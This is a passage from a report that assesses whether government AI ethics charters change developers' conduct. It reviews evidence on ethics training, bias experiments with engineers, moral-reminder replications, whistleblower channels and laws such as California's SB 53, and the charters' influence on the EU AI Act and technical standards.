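Randomised trials give firmer evidence that teaching has some effect. Ethical Psychology (2024) summarises a preprint that pooled 66 such trials in schools and universities and found an average effect of 0.54. Courses with ethics discussions worked better than lectures alone. CathNews reports on a larger review, led by Geetanjali Basarkod, of 92 trials with nearly 13,000 students in 20 countries. According to Noetel, one of the reviewers, ethics education improved students' moral sensitivity, judgement and motivation, but the trials did not measure long-term behaviour.

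### Which courses did best

Medeiros and colleagues also compared types of course and trainee. The figures below are their effect sizes, as Gulseren and Turner report them.

| Course or trainees | Reasoning, decisions and conduct | Attitudes, awareness and judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 hours | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 4–9 hours | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 10–24 hours | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 25–44 hours | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 45 hours or more | 0.32 | 0.22 |
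| Undergraduates | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Working professionals | 1.11 | 0.13 |
| Information technology | 0.65 | Not reported |

The best results came from workshops of about a day for working professionals, with frequent practice. That would suit software companies, which are unlikely to release developers for a 45-hour course. But these comparisons are between different studies, and professionals who attend a one-day workshop may differ in many ways from undergraduates in a compulsory module.

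Two other comparisons suggest that a company should expect a smaller effect. In the sciences, voluntary courses had an effect of 0.52 and mandatory ones 0.26. In an earlier meta-analysis of 26 science courses, the effect was 0.61 when the researcher evaluating the course had also taught it, and 0.29 when someone else had. A company that required every developer to attend and had an outsider evaluate the training would probably see effects closer to the lower figures.

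The content of a course also matters, and going through a charter's principles may be one of the weaker ways to teach it. Waples and colleagues found an effect of only 0.12 for programmes that focused on compliance. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) analysed 30 studies of courses for researchers. Discussing ethical standards and applying them to practical problems improved people's knowledge. On the other outcomes, successful courses tended to leave the standards out, and the best approach was to involve learners emotionally in working out how to handle a problem. A course that goes through Australia's eight principles one by one would therefore probably improve developers' knowledge of the principles but do little else.

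Some training may do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* (2019) reports that an intervention to discourage dubious methods had no clear benefit and, if anything, tended to encourage researchers to rationalise them. It also cites evidence that some courses leave trainees overconfident about handling ethical problems. A programmer with a certificate in responsible AI might be less inclined to ask a colleague about the gap between men and women.

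### Four hundred engineers and a biased dataset

Three studies tested some form of ethical guidance on people building software or learning to. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested reminders, technical advice, incentives and better data. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested a document describing a dataset. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) tested a step-by-step method for making ethical decisions.

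| Study | Participants | Task | Control group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | About 400 machine-learning engineers, mostly students | Build a model that predicts maths scores | Yes, random | The models' predictions |
| Boyd | 23 machine-learning practitioners and students | Plan a face recognition system | Yes, random | What people said while working |
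| Vakkuri and Kemell | Five teams of four or five students | Design a prototype over ten weeks | No | What teams said afterwards |

Only the first study, by Cowgill and colleagues, measured real output. About four-fifths of its engineers were taking a university machine-learning bootcamp, and 31% of the bootcamp's students had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers. Each engineer had to write a program to predict maths ability from the kind of information found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

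The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The control group got training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, which disadvantaged women. A second group got representative data. The third got the control group's data plus a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder, plus a jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. To check for discrimination, they had the programs score pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

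Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, and better data did the most to reduce them. About a third of the benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. Cowgill and colleagues argue that this is because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good. Incentives may therefore do little for engineers who have only flawed data.

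The reminder made the programs more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance rather than bias. Suppose a woman would really score 60, and three engineers' programs predict 44, 52 and 60. The average prediction is 8 points too low. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, the predictions might become 50, 52 and 54. The average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, would fall from about 107 to 67, but the average prediction would still be 8 points too low.

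Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it didn't follow its advice, and the group as a whole did worse than the group that got only the reminder. The engineers who understood the paper may also have been better programmers, so the paper may not account for all of the reduction. When Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered the trial, they already suspected that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply such guidance.

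The experiment rewarded engineers for correcting bias more than most workplaces do. The students' grades and the freelancers' bonuses depended on accurate predictions for a representative population, so an engineer who corrected the bias would get a better grade or a larger bonus. The recruitment programmer's client may never check how well the model scores women. On the other hand, a programmer today can give a technical paper to a coding agent, which may apply it more reliably than a student with a homework deadline, though someone still has to think of doing so.

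Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote fairer programs. A course meant to rid developers of their prejudices would therefore have been unlikely to help much with this task. A charter could do more if it persuaded a company to collect representative data, but someone above the programmer usually makes that decision.

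### Noticing a problem in unfamiliar data

Boyd studied an earlier step, which is whether people notice that something is wrong. She asked 23 practitioners, with an average of 3.5 years' experience, to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned software for a chain of jewellery shops. The software was meant to detect faces, recognise repeat thieves and eventually spot suspicious behaviour. The sample of training photos was 71% men and 89% white people, by Boyd's own classification. She gave 11 of the practitioners, chosen at random, a "datasheet", a standard document that explains where a dataset came from, what it contains and how it should be used.

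Seven of the 11 practitioners with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. The groups were so small that, if the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time. The study also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have helped practitioners in both groups notice the problems.

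By the end of the interview that followed, 22 of the 23 had mentioned an ethical issue, seven of them only when Boyd asked directly. Nearly all could therefore see a problem once prompted, and the datasheet may have helped by raising the subject while they were working. One practitioner first dismissed most of the document as irrelevant to the task, but after reading that nobody had analysed the project's effect on the people in the photos, said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

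Boyd had written the datasheet herself, and she stated in it that the people in the photos were mostly white and male. A company might be less open in its own datasheet. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from the standard datasheet without connecting them to responsible AI. People who don't see why a question matters may give answers that don't alert readers to problems.

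Nobody in Boyd's study built a model, so the study can't show whether noticing a problem leads to a fairer system. Some of the proposed remedies were doubtful. One practitioner planned to darken the skin in the existing photos automatically. Another considered this but rejected it because facial features differ as well as skin tone.

### A method that students had to use

Vakkuri and Kemell studied what happens when developers are required to consider ethics. They taught bachelor's students at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics that runs from reviewing a problem to defending a decision. The students had to use it in their projects, much as developers might have to do an ethics review under a client's contract.

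All five teams criticized the nine-step ethics method used in their course. One called it a burden and said they remembered it only after they had designed something. The teams cared more about whether their product was viable, whether they would finish on time and how they compared with the other teams. They discussed ethics mostly in ordinary conversation, then fitted the results into the nine steps to satisfy the course.

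Even so, the requirement had some effect. Each team wrote down its decisions and the reasons for them, and the discussions made the students think about their own responsibility. One team decided that its vehicle should recognise its owner biometrically so that nobody else could misuse it. But the method didn't settle who would be accountable if something went wrong. Some teams argued that they weren't accountable because they had made only a prototype.

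Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers act more responsibly. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't know what the student teams would have discussed without the tool, and they acknowledged that any other tool might have worked as well. They also concluded that commitment ends when outside pressure ends. This is plausible, since no team wanted to keep using the tool, but they interviewed the students after the course and didn't follow them into later projects.

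The researchers defend using students by citing research in which students and professionals performed similarly on software tasks, but the two groups may differ more in their ethical choices. In the ACM experiment, professionals were about twice as likely as students to be willing to write the test-evading software.

### Showing people a moral code once

The cheapest form of training is a reminder, such as a poster or a page of principles that employees must read on their first day. Psychologists once had striking evidence that reminders work. In *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008), Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then to solve number puzzles. Students who couldn't cheat solved 3.1 on average. Among students who could overstate their scores undetected, those who had recalled books reported solving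 4.2, and those who had recalled the Commandments reported 2.8.

Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, and their main analysis covered 4,674 people at 19 of them. Participants who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more puzzles after recalling the Ten Commandments than after recalling books (confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more). The original experiment found 1.4 fewer, and the replication rules out an effect close to that size.

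In another famous study, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people gave more honest information when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Part of their evidence came from car insurance customers who reported their mileage. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published six new studies, with nearly 6,000 participants in all, that found no such effect. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated.

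*The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence that moral messages change behaviour as "mixed", which leaves open that they sometimes work. But the most encouraging experiments on reminders did not hold up when checked, so a government has little reason to think that showing developers a charter once will make them more honest or careful.

A charter could still tell developers something new, whereas everyone who took the puzzle test already knew that lying about a score was wrong. But timing would matter, because a new employee may read a charter months before a client sets a tight deadline, while Boyd's practitioners had the datasheet open as they worked. The oldest meta-analysis that Gulseren and Turner compared, from 1990, found that the effects of ethics courses didn't last, though it covered only four studies.

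### Who provides the training?

South Korea was the only one of the six governments behind the eight charters compared earlier that planned to provide ethics education itself. It never issued its robot charter, so at most two charters, its 2020 and 2026 ones, come with government training. Neither includes a budget for teaching developers.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation comparing developers who received this teaching with those who didn't. The 2026 principles are too recent to evaluate, and the earlier programme would be hard to judge because most of the people it aimed to teach will never build an AI system.

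## Do whistleblower channels change conduct?

Training might teach the recruitment programmer to notice that the model shortlists fewer women, but it won't help much if the manager ships the model anyway. The programmer would then need somebody else to tell. A whistleblower channel is a protected way to report wrongdoing, either inside an organisation or to an outside authority. None of the eight charters compared earlier gives employees one, so the evidence comes mostly from companies and newer laws.

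### Surfacing and deterrence

A whistleblower channel could change conduct by bringing problems to someone who can fix them. For example, the programmer could report the gap between men and women to an ethics officer, who could then delay the release. This works only if the programmer uses the channel and the officer understands the problem and has power over the product. Many of the AI ethics staff described earlier lacked that power.

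A channel could also deter misconduct. A manager who knows that any of five colleagues might report a biased model may never ask them to ship it. Deterrence can work even if nobody files a report, as long as people believe that reports have consequences.

In the earlier example, a $100,000 fine with a 5% chance of detection did not outweigh the $20,000 cost of holding back the model. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that an employee tells the regulator. The chance of detection rises to about 29% and the expected fine to about $29,000, so waiting becomes cheaper. But this depends on there being a fine, and a company whose model breaches only a charter risks no more than embarrassment.

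The number of reports a whistleblower channel receives is a poor measure of its effect on conduct. Suppose employees at one company commit 100 breaches a year and colleagues report 10 of them, while employees at another commit 40 and colleagues report 20. The second company receives twice as many reports despite having less than half as many breaches. A new channel could therefore produce more reports while conduct improves. A channel could also receive no reports, either because it deterred all misconduct or because nobody trusted it.

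### Who reports, and who suffers for it

Somers (2001), in *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, surveyed 613 American management accountants. Those whose companies had a code of ethics perceived less wrongdoing but were no more inclined to report what they saw. If the codes improved conduct, they probably didn't do so by increasing reporting. The companies with codes also placed more value on responsibility to society, so they may have behaved better even before adopting them.

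In the survey, professional codes had no detectable relationship with wrongdoing or reporting. That is discouraging for charters, which, like professional codes, come from outside the company. But professional codes usually give little guidance on whom to tell, so the survey doesn't show what effect a charter with a protected reporting channel would have.

Most research on who blows the whistle asks people what they would do. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people. They found that the characteristics of people, workplaces and wrongdoing they examined were more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting. To their surprise, people were more willing to report wrongdoers they were close to. That may hold for answers to a questionnaire but not for a programmer who has lunch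 with the manager every day.

Their results on retaliation are more useful for designing a channel. Features of the situation, such as whether superiors supported the employee, predicted retaliation better than the whistleblower's personal characteristics did. So recruiting braver programmers probably won't help much if their managers still decide their pay and promotion.

Oelrich (2021) noted in *Intention without action* that scholars still doubted whether intentions predict whistleblowing but had done little to test this since a 2005 meta-analysis. An experiment in which programmers read about a new reporting line and promise to use it would therefore be weak evidence that the line changes conduct.

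### Two million reports

The best evidence on company channels comes from records of the reports they receive. Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies (*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*). The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells telephone and web reporting systems.

Companies with more whistleblower reports later faced fewer government fines and lawsuits, and paid less when they did face them. In a 2018 article on this research, Stubben and Welch reported that companies whose employees used the reporting system one standard deviation more than average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over three years.

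Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* says the study helps clarify whether a busy hotline is a sign of a healthy company or a toxic one. The companies with the most reports had less legal trouble, but they should have had more if reports mostly reflected misconduct. This is a good reason not to treat a busy hotline as bad news.

The study is weaker evidence that a channel improves conduct. According to an interview with Welch on JD Supra, a legal news site, companies with robust reporting systems were also more profitable. Good management may explain the fewer lawsuits, the higher profits and employees' trust in the hotline. Every company in the data already had a reporting system, so the study compared companies with busy and quiet channels, not companies with and without one. A company that hears of a problem early may also settle it privately, which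 would reduce lawsuits without preventing the misconduct.

Channels may also do little on their own. Kaptein's 2015 survey linked a reporting line to better behaviour only indirectly. That makes sense if a report matters mainly because of how people respond to it.

### Volkswagen's engineers did object

Volkswagen's emissions fraud, the real counterpart of the test-evading software in the ACM experiment, began with a report that had no effect. In 2006 the company could not build a diesel engine that met American pollution limits and still appealed to buyers, so it decided to use software that recognised official tests and ran the full emissions controls only during them.

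Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a statement of facts about its cheating on diesel emissions tests. According to the statement, lower-level engineers objected to the cheating software in autumn 2006, with their supervisors' support, and took the matter to a more senior manager. The manager decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

The engineers did not go to the authorities. Independent researchers exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014, after Volkswagen had sold millions of the cars. In August 2015 an employee told Californian regulators about the software, against supervisors' instructions, but the regulators were already pressing the company for an explanation.

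Volkswagen engineers raised the fraud with a manager who could have stopped it within months, but that manager wanted it to continue. The engineers already knew it was wrong and said so, so a better-worded code could hardly have helped. They needed a way to go past the manager to the board or a regulator, and some assurance that they would keep their jobs. Germany had no general law protecting whistleblowers until 2023.

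After its emissions scandal broke, Volkswagen promised not to dismiss employees who came forward by the end of November 2015, and about 50 reportedly did. That suggests fear had kept people quiet. But prosecutors were already investigating, which also made silence riskier, so the promise may not be the only reason employees came forward.

### Speaking up at AI companies

Cheating an emissions test was illegal, so a report to a regulator would have described a crime. But staff at AI companies often worry about dangers that don't involve breaking any law, and they may also have a lot of money at stake.

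*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it, which risked losing him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. In June that year, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect reports of illegal acts.

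Kokotajlo's case changed how OpenAI treats people who leave, but not how it builds models. The change came through publicity rather than a whistleblower channel.

More recent disputes are harder to judge. OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. In June, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reported a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company. Kim claims that a co-founder rejected his repeated calls for safety measures on the chatbot Grok, then fired him just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. If his allegations are true, Kim objected inside the company, as Volkswagen's engineers did, and lost his job for it.

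### What the new laws protect

California's SB 53, as published on FindLaw, also bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" for reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on their response, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom the report accuses. If the quarterly rule had applied to Volkswagen, the engineers' objection could have reached the board without the senior manager's permission.

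The protection is narrow, however. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it isn't clear how many people that includes. It doesn't cover contractors, although AI companies often use them to test models. The danger they report must involve a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in particular ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial amount for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

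A biased recruitment model falls far short of that threshold. If the programmer worked in California, they would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That law would protect them for reporting suspected discrimination, but not for reporting a breach of a non-binding charter.

SB 53 shows a way around this problem. Large developers now break the law if they ignore their own published safety frameworks, and LawAI concludes that the law protects any employee who reports this. A government could do the same with a charter by requiring companies to publish how they apply its principles and protecting employees who report that a company isn't doing what it published.

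In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, launched a tool that lets whistleblowers report directly to it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers among those who can use it. The European Commission's official page, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, says people can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

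For the tool's first eight months, though, people who used it lacked full legal protection. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reported that the EU's whistleblower directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act only from 2 August 2026. The directive also requires organisations with at least 50 staff to set up internal reporting channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

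The United States has no federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to committee the same day. More than a year later, the bill-tracking site Legisletter listed no further action, and only one of the committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

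The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it is much broader than SB 53. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object to a clause that protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. A company could then defend itself by pointing to any response, however weak.

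Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill does not cover researchers at independent organisations who test a company's models but are not its employees or contractors. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could be in this position. They may see more than any other outsider, and a company could end their access if it disliked a report.

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Status | Use on record |
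|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' own channels | Usually employees, sometimes contractors | Whatever the company's policy allows | Required of large developers in California | Very few public figures |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No public count yet |
| EU AI Office tool | People who work with AI providers | Breaches of the AI Act | Open since November 2025 | No count on the tool's page |
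| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law and substantial dangers | Proposed | None |

### Do staff know and trust the channels?

Employees can't use a whistleblower channel they don't know exists. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports interviews with current and former staff, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Such consequences are hard to address by law, because an employee would struggle to prove, for example, that a dull assignment was a punishment.

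Interviews like these can't show how common the distrust is, and people who talk to campaigners may be unusually worried. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and Coventry University have designed a broader survey, now under way, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what staff know about whistleblowing channels and what stops them from speaking up. All questions are optional and respondents needn't name their employer. This should encourage honest answers, but it will make it hard to tell who answered or to compare companies.

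Some distrust of whistleblower channels may be reasonable. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked AI companies who receives whistleblowers' reports, one listed only its human resources department and direct disclosure to an authority. Another listed a board member or committee, a compliance or risk officer, its lawyers, human resources and an independent third party. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute.

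SB 53 may make covered employees more aware of their rights, because developers must either display a notice of those rights or send employees one every year and have them acknowledge it. Trust in the channels will depend more on what happens to the first people who use them. The attorney general also needs staff who can tell a serious technical warning from a mistaken one. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reported that the office was hiring an AI expert. Without such expertise, New York City checked hiring audits poorly.

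### What use is on record?

Most whistleblowers in the public record went around the official channels or gave up on them. AIWI has collected six cases of named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from AI and large technology companies. It credits one insider's testimony with shaping online safety laws in the EU and Britain, and another's reports to American regulators with contributing to the recall of two million vehicles. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers, so it has reason to emphasise the successes, and a collection of known cases leaves out people who were ignored.

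Reporting to an outside authority clearly can change what companies do, but neither of those two cases concerned an AI ethics charter. In both, the insider gave information to people who could make or enforce law, and a charter rarely has such people behind it.

Successful internal reports would be much less visible. If a developer uses a hotline and the company quietly fixes a model, neither has much reason to announce it. Figures from finance suggest that many reports start internally. According to *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of the people who received awards from the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem at work. Their employers had failed to deal with the problem, so the figure does not show how often internal reports succeed.

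California will probably produce the first official count of AI whistleblower reports. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, but it requires the attorney general to produce an anonymised summary of them every year from 2027. A low number could mean that developers are careful, that the law covers few employees or that staff are afraid to report. The summary would be far more informative if it also recorded how many reports led a company to delay a release or change a model.

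## Can a charter matter if developers never read it?

Enforcement, training and whistleblower channels all work on people inside companies. A charter's defenders can reply that it doesn't have to reach those people. Most drivers have never read a brake regulation, but they stop sooner because a manufacturer had to follow one. Similarly, a law, contract, technical standard or company rule that began as a charter might make the recruitment programmer check for bias.

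The strongest defence of charters is that they can influence the rules developers must follow, but this is easy to overstate. Almost every recent rule on AI came after some charter, so the order of events proves little. A draft rule that changed to match a charter is better evidence, as is a statement from officials naming the charter as their source. Even then, officials might have written much the same rule without it.

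### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The best-documented way a charter can affect developers who never read it is by influencing law. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, recounts that in 2018 the European Commission resisted calls for new laws on AI. The GDPR was just taking effect, and industry warned that regulation would stifle innovation. The Commission instead appointed 52 experts, about half of them from industry, to write voluntary guidelines. In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements.

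Two years later the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* states that the Commission derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. The table matches the two lists by subject.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest binding requirement for high-risk systems in the 2021 proposal |
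|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, accuracy and security |
| Privacy and data governance | Data and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency and information for users |
| Accountability | Documentation and record-keeping |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | None of its own, though the rules on data cover bias |
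| Societal and environmental wellbeing | None |

Five of the seven requirements have a recognisable counterpart in the Act. Together with the officials' own account, this is good evidence that the guidelines shaped what the law contains. But the Act's system of checks before sale comes from EU law on products such as toys and medical devices. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, also note that the proposal was an attempt to define "Lawful AI", which the guidelines had not addressed.

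The guidelines probably did less to bring about the decision to legislate. In June 2019 the expert group recommended new legal safeguards, and a few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become Commission president, promised a law. Smuha writes that "we will never know" whether the recommendations were a catalyst. The Commission attributed the decision to von der Leyen's promise and to requests from the European Parliament and national leaders. Parliament supplied its own draft law in October 2020. The Commission also wanted to prevent member states from passing conflicting rules. Europe would probably have had an AI law without the guidelines, although perhaps with a different list of requirements.

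Legislators kept references to the guidelines in the final Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties. Recital 27 describes the seven principles as non-binding. According to the European Commission's page on Recital 7, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

The Act lists employment among its high-risk areas, so its requirements cover the recruitment model if the company sells it in the EU. But the Act leaves many of the checks to the companies themselves, which is also one of the charter's main weaknesses, and for this reason Smuha doubts that the Act will protect people as well as it is meant to.

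The OECD's influence on the Act was narrower but is easier to trace. The Commission had proposed to define AI partly through a list of techniques that it could amend. Legislators rejected this and modelled their definition on the OECD's to align with other countries. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. California used similar wording in SB 53. The case that the OECD influenced the Act is strong, because the draft moved towards the OECD's text and legislators had a clear reason for the change. However, the OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating, so each probably influenced the other. A definition also determines only which systems a law covers, not how developers must build them.

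### Contracts, standards and company rules

Governments buy a lot of software, and they could refuse to buy any that breaks their own principles. The EU's expert group wanted its guidelines to be mandatory in the public sector. In New Zealand, some agencies that signed the algorithm charter reported asking vendors more questions about bias, which is weaker than refusing to buy. If a government client's contract required the recruitment company to report shortlisting rates for men and women, the programmer would have to calculate them before Friday. But an agency could write that clause without a charter.

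Technical standards are closer to developers' work than charters are. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires organisations to set a policy, assess risks and assign responsibilities, and outside auditors can certify compliance. Companies in the AI Index survey named it as an influence more than twice as often as they named the OECD principles. Its objectives include fairness, transparency and accountability, which most charters also contain. This overlap may not come from the charters, because the international committee behind the standard began work in 2017, before most governments had published one. Both may have drawn on the same debate.

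*In defense of ethical guidelines* (Lundgren, 2023) describes a case with a clearer link. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a discussion document on ethical design that became the starting point for several standards. This shows that principles can become standards, though the IEEE isn't a government.

In the EU, a principle can reach developers through both law and standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that, under the AI Act, providers test high-risk systems against European standards before adding the CE mark, which allows a product onto the European market. The principle can lose some of its content in this process. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, describes the European committee's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and suggests a benchmarking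 institute to address questions the committee avoids or answers inadequately. A procedural standard might require the recruitment company to record how it tested for bias without specifying whether 40 men and 30 women is acceptable.

Companies can also copy a charter into their own rules, as some Korean companies may have done. The EU's pilot is firmer evidence, because the 350 organisations were trying out a checklist based on the guidelines, but it doesn't show that any of them changed a system. Google, by contrast, published its principles in 2018 after employees protested against Project Maven, a military contract for analysing drone footage. In 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Companies can easily abandon principles they adopt voluntarily, whether or not the principles came from a government.

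The evidence is thinnest for university teaching. MOOC.fi's *Ethics as doing*, part of a free online course, discusses the role of AI guidelines, so some teachers use such documents. But a university might add an ethics course because of a scandal or student demand, and nobody appears to have traced one to a government charter. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) cites a study of 12 Australian university curricula that covered professionalism but neglected wider effects on society. Some courses elsewhere left ethics to the last few sessions, if time allowed. Most of this research dates from 2020 or 2021, before charters had much time to affect teaching.

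### Why principles worked better in medicine

The best-known critics of charters mostly doubt that principles can guide developers directly, but some of their arguments also apply to indirect influence. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) notes that AI charters had converged on principles much like the four of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice), which have strongly influenced doctors. He argues that those principles work because medicine has four kinds of support for them that AI development lacks.

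Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a legal duty to act in their patients' interests. An AI company's main duties are to its shareholders, so a programmer who wants to protect job applicants may have to oppose the employer. Doctors have also spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, sometimes after atrocities such as the Nazi experiments that led to the Nuremberg Code. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their decisions harm.

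Medicine also has proven methods for applying principles, including ethics committees, professional boards and precedents from earlier cases. Researchers have developed ways to build values into software, but have mostly tested them in universities, where there is less commercial pressure. Finally, medicine has malpractice law and licensing boards, while software engineering has no equivalent.

These premises were largely accurate in 2019, and most still are, although laws such as the AI Act have since made companies more accountable. But a comparison with one profession can't show that principles need all four supports. For example, hygiene rules and inspections improve restaurant kitchens, even though restaurants exist to make money and cooks rarely need a licence.

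Mittelstadt claims only that principles are not enough alone, a more modest conclusion than the one given in many summaries. He recommends independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk AI. He also accepts that AI ethics "could be deemed successful" if it led to a unified regulatory framework with clear duties to users. The AI Act meets this condition only partly. It gives providers duties, but regulates AI much as the EU regulates products, and gives the people affected by AI few rights of their own.

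Medical ethics has also affected practice indirectly, through law. Corrêa and colleagues consider bioethics a success because its debates, on subjects such as human cloning, eventually influenced legislation. But the law sometimes came before the principles. The US Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974 after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Belmont Report set out ethical principles for research in 1978.

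### Incentives and distraction

Besides the commercial pressure and lack of training described earlier, Hagendorff points out that anyone who breaks the guidelines risks only a damaged reputation or expulsion from a professional body. Ethics therefore gives way when it costs money. He quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who compared ethics to "a bicycle brake on an intercontinental airplane".

This conclusion has exceptions, and Hagendorff discusses one. Google withdrew from Project Maven after its employees protested. He suggests that the company may have done so to protect its reputation, which would make this an economic decision too. If so, a charter can work through the same incentive, because it gives employees and journalists a public standard to cite. Researchers similarly checked Australian agencies against the government's transparency rule. Public pressure is less likely to work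 on the recruitment company, which few journalists have heard of.

Munn goes further and argues that AI principles do harm. He calls them meaningless because companies can define a word like "fairness" to suit a product they have already designed. He also calls them isolated, because the industry and the universities that supply its staff neglect ethics, and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. As an example, he cites the outside council that Google announced in 2019. It was meant to review the company's AI projects but had no power to stop any of them.

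These three premises suggest that principles achieve little, but they don't show that principles are harmful. To show harm, Munn also needs the premise that the money and expertise spent on principles would otherwise go to something better, such as auditing. He describes a "zero-sum world" but gives no figures. The EU is a counterexample, since the experts who wrote its guidelines recommended new legal safeguards two months later. Also, the philosophers and lawyers who draft principles can't always audit a model. But ministers have limited time, and one who has just launched a charter may feel that AI is dealt with.

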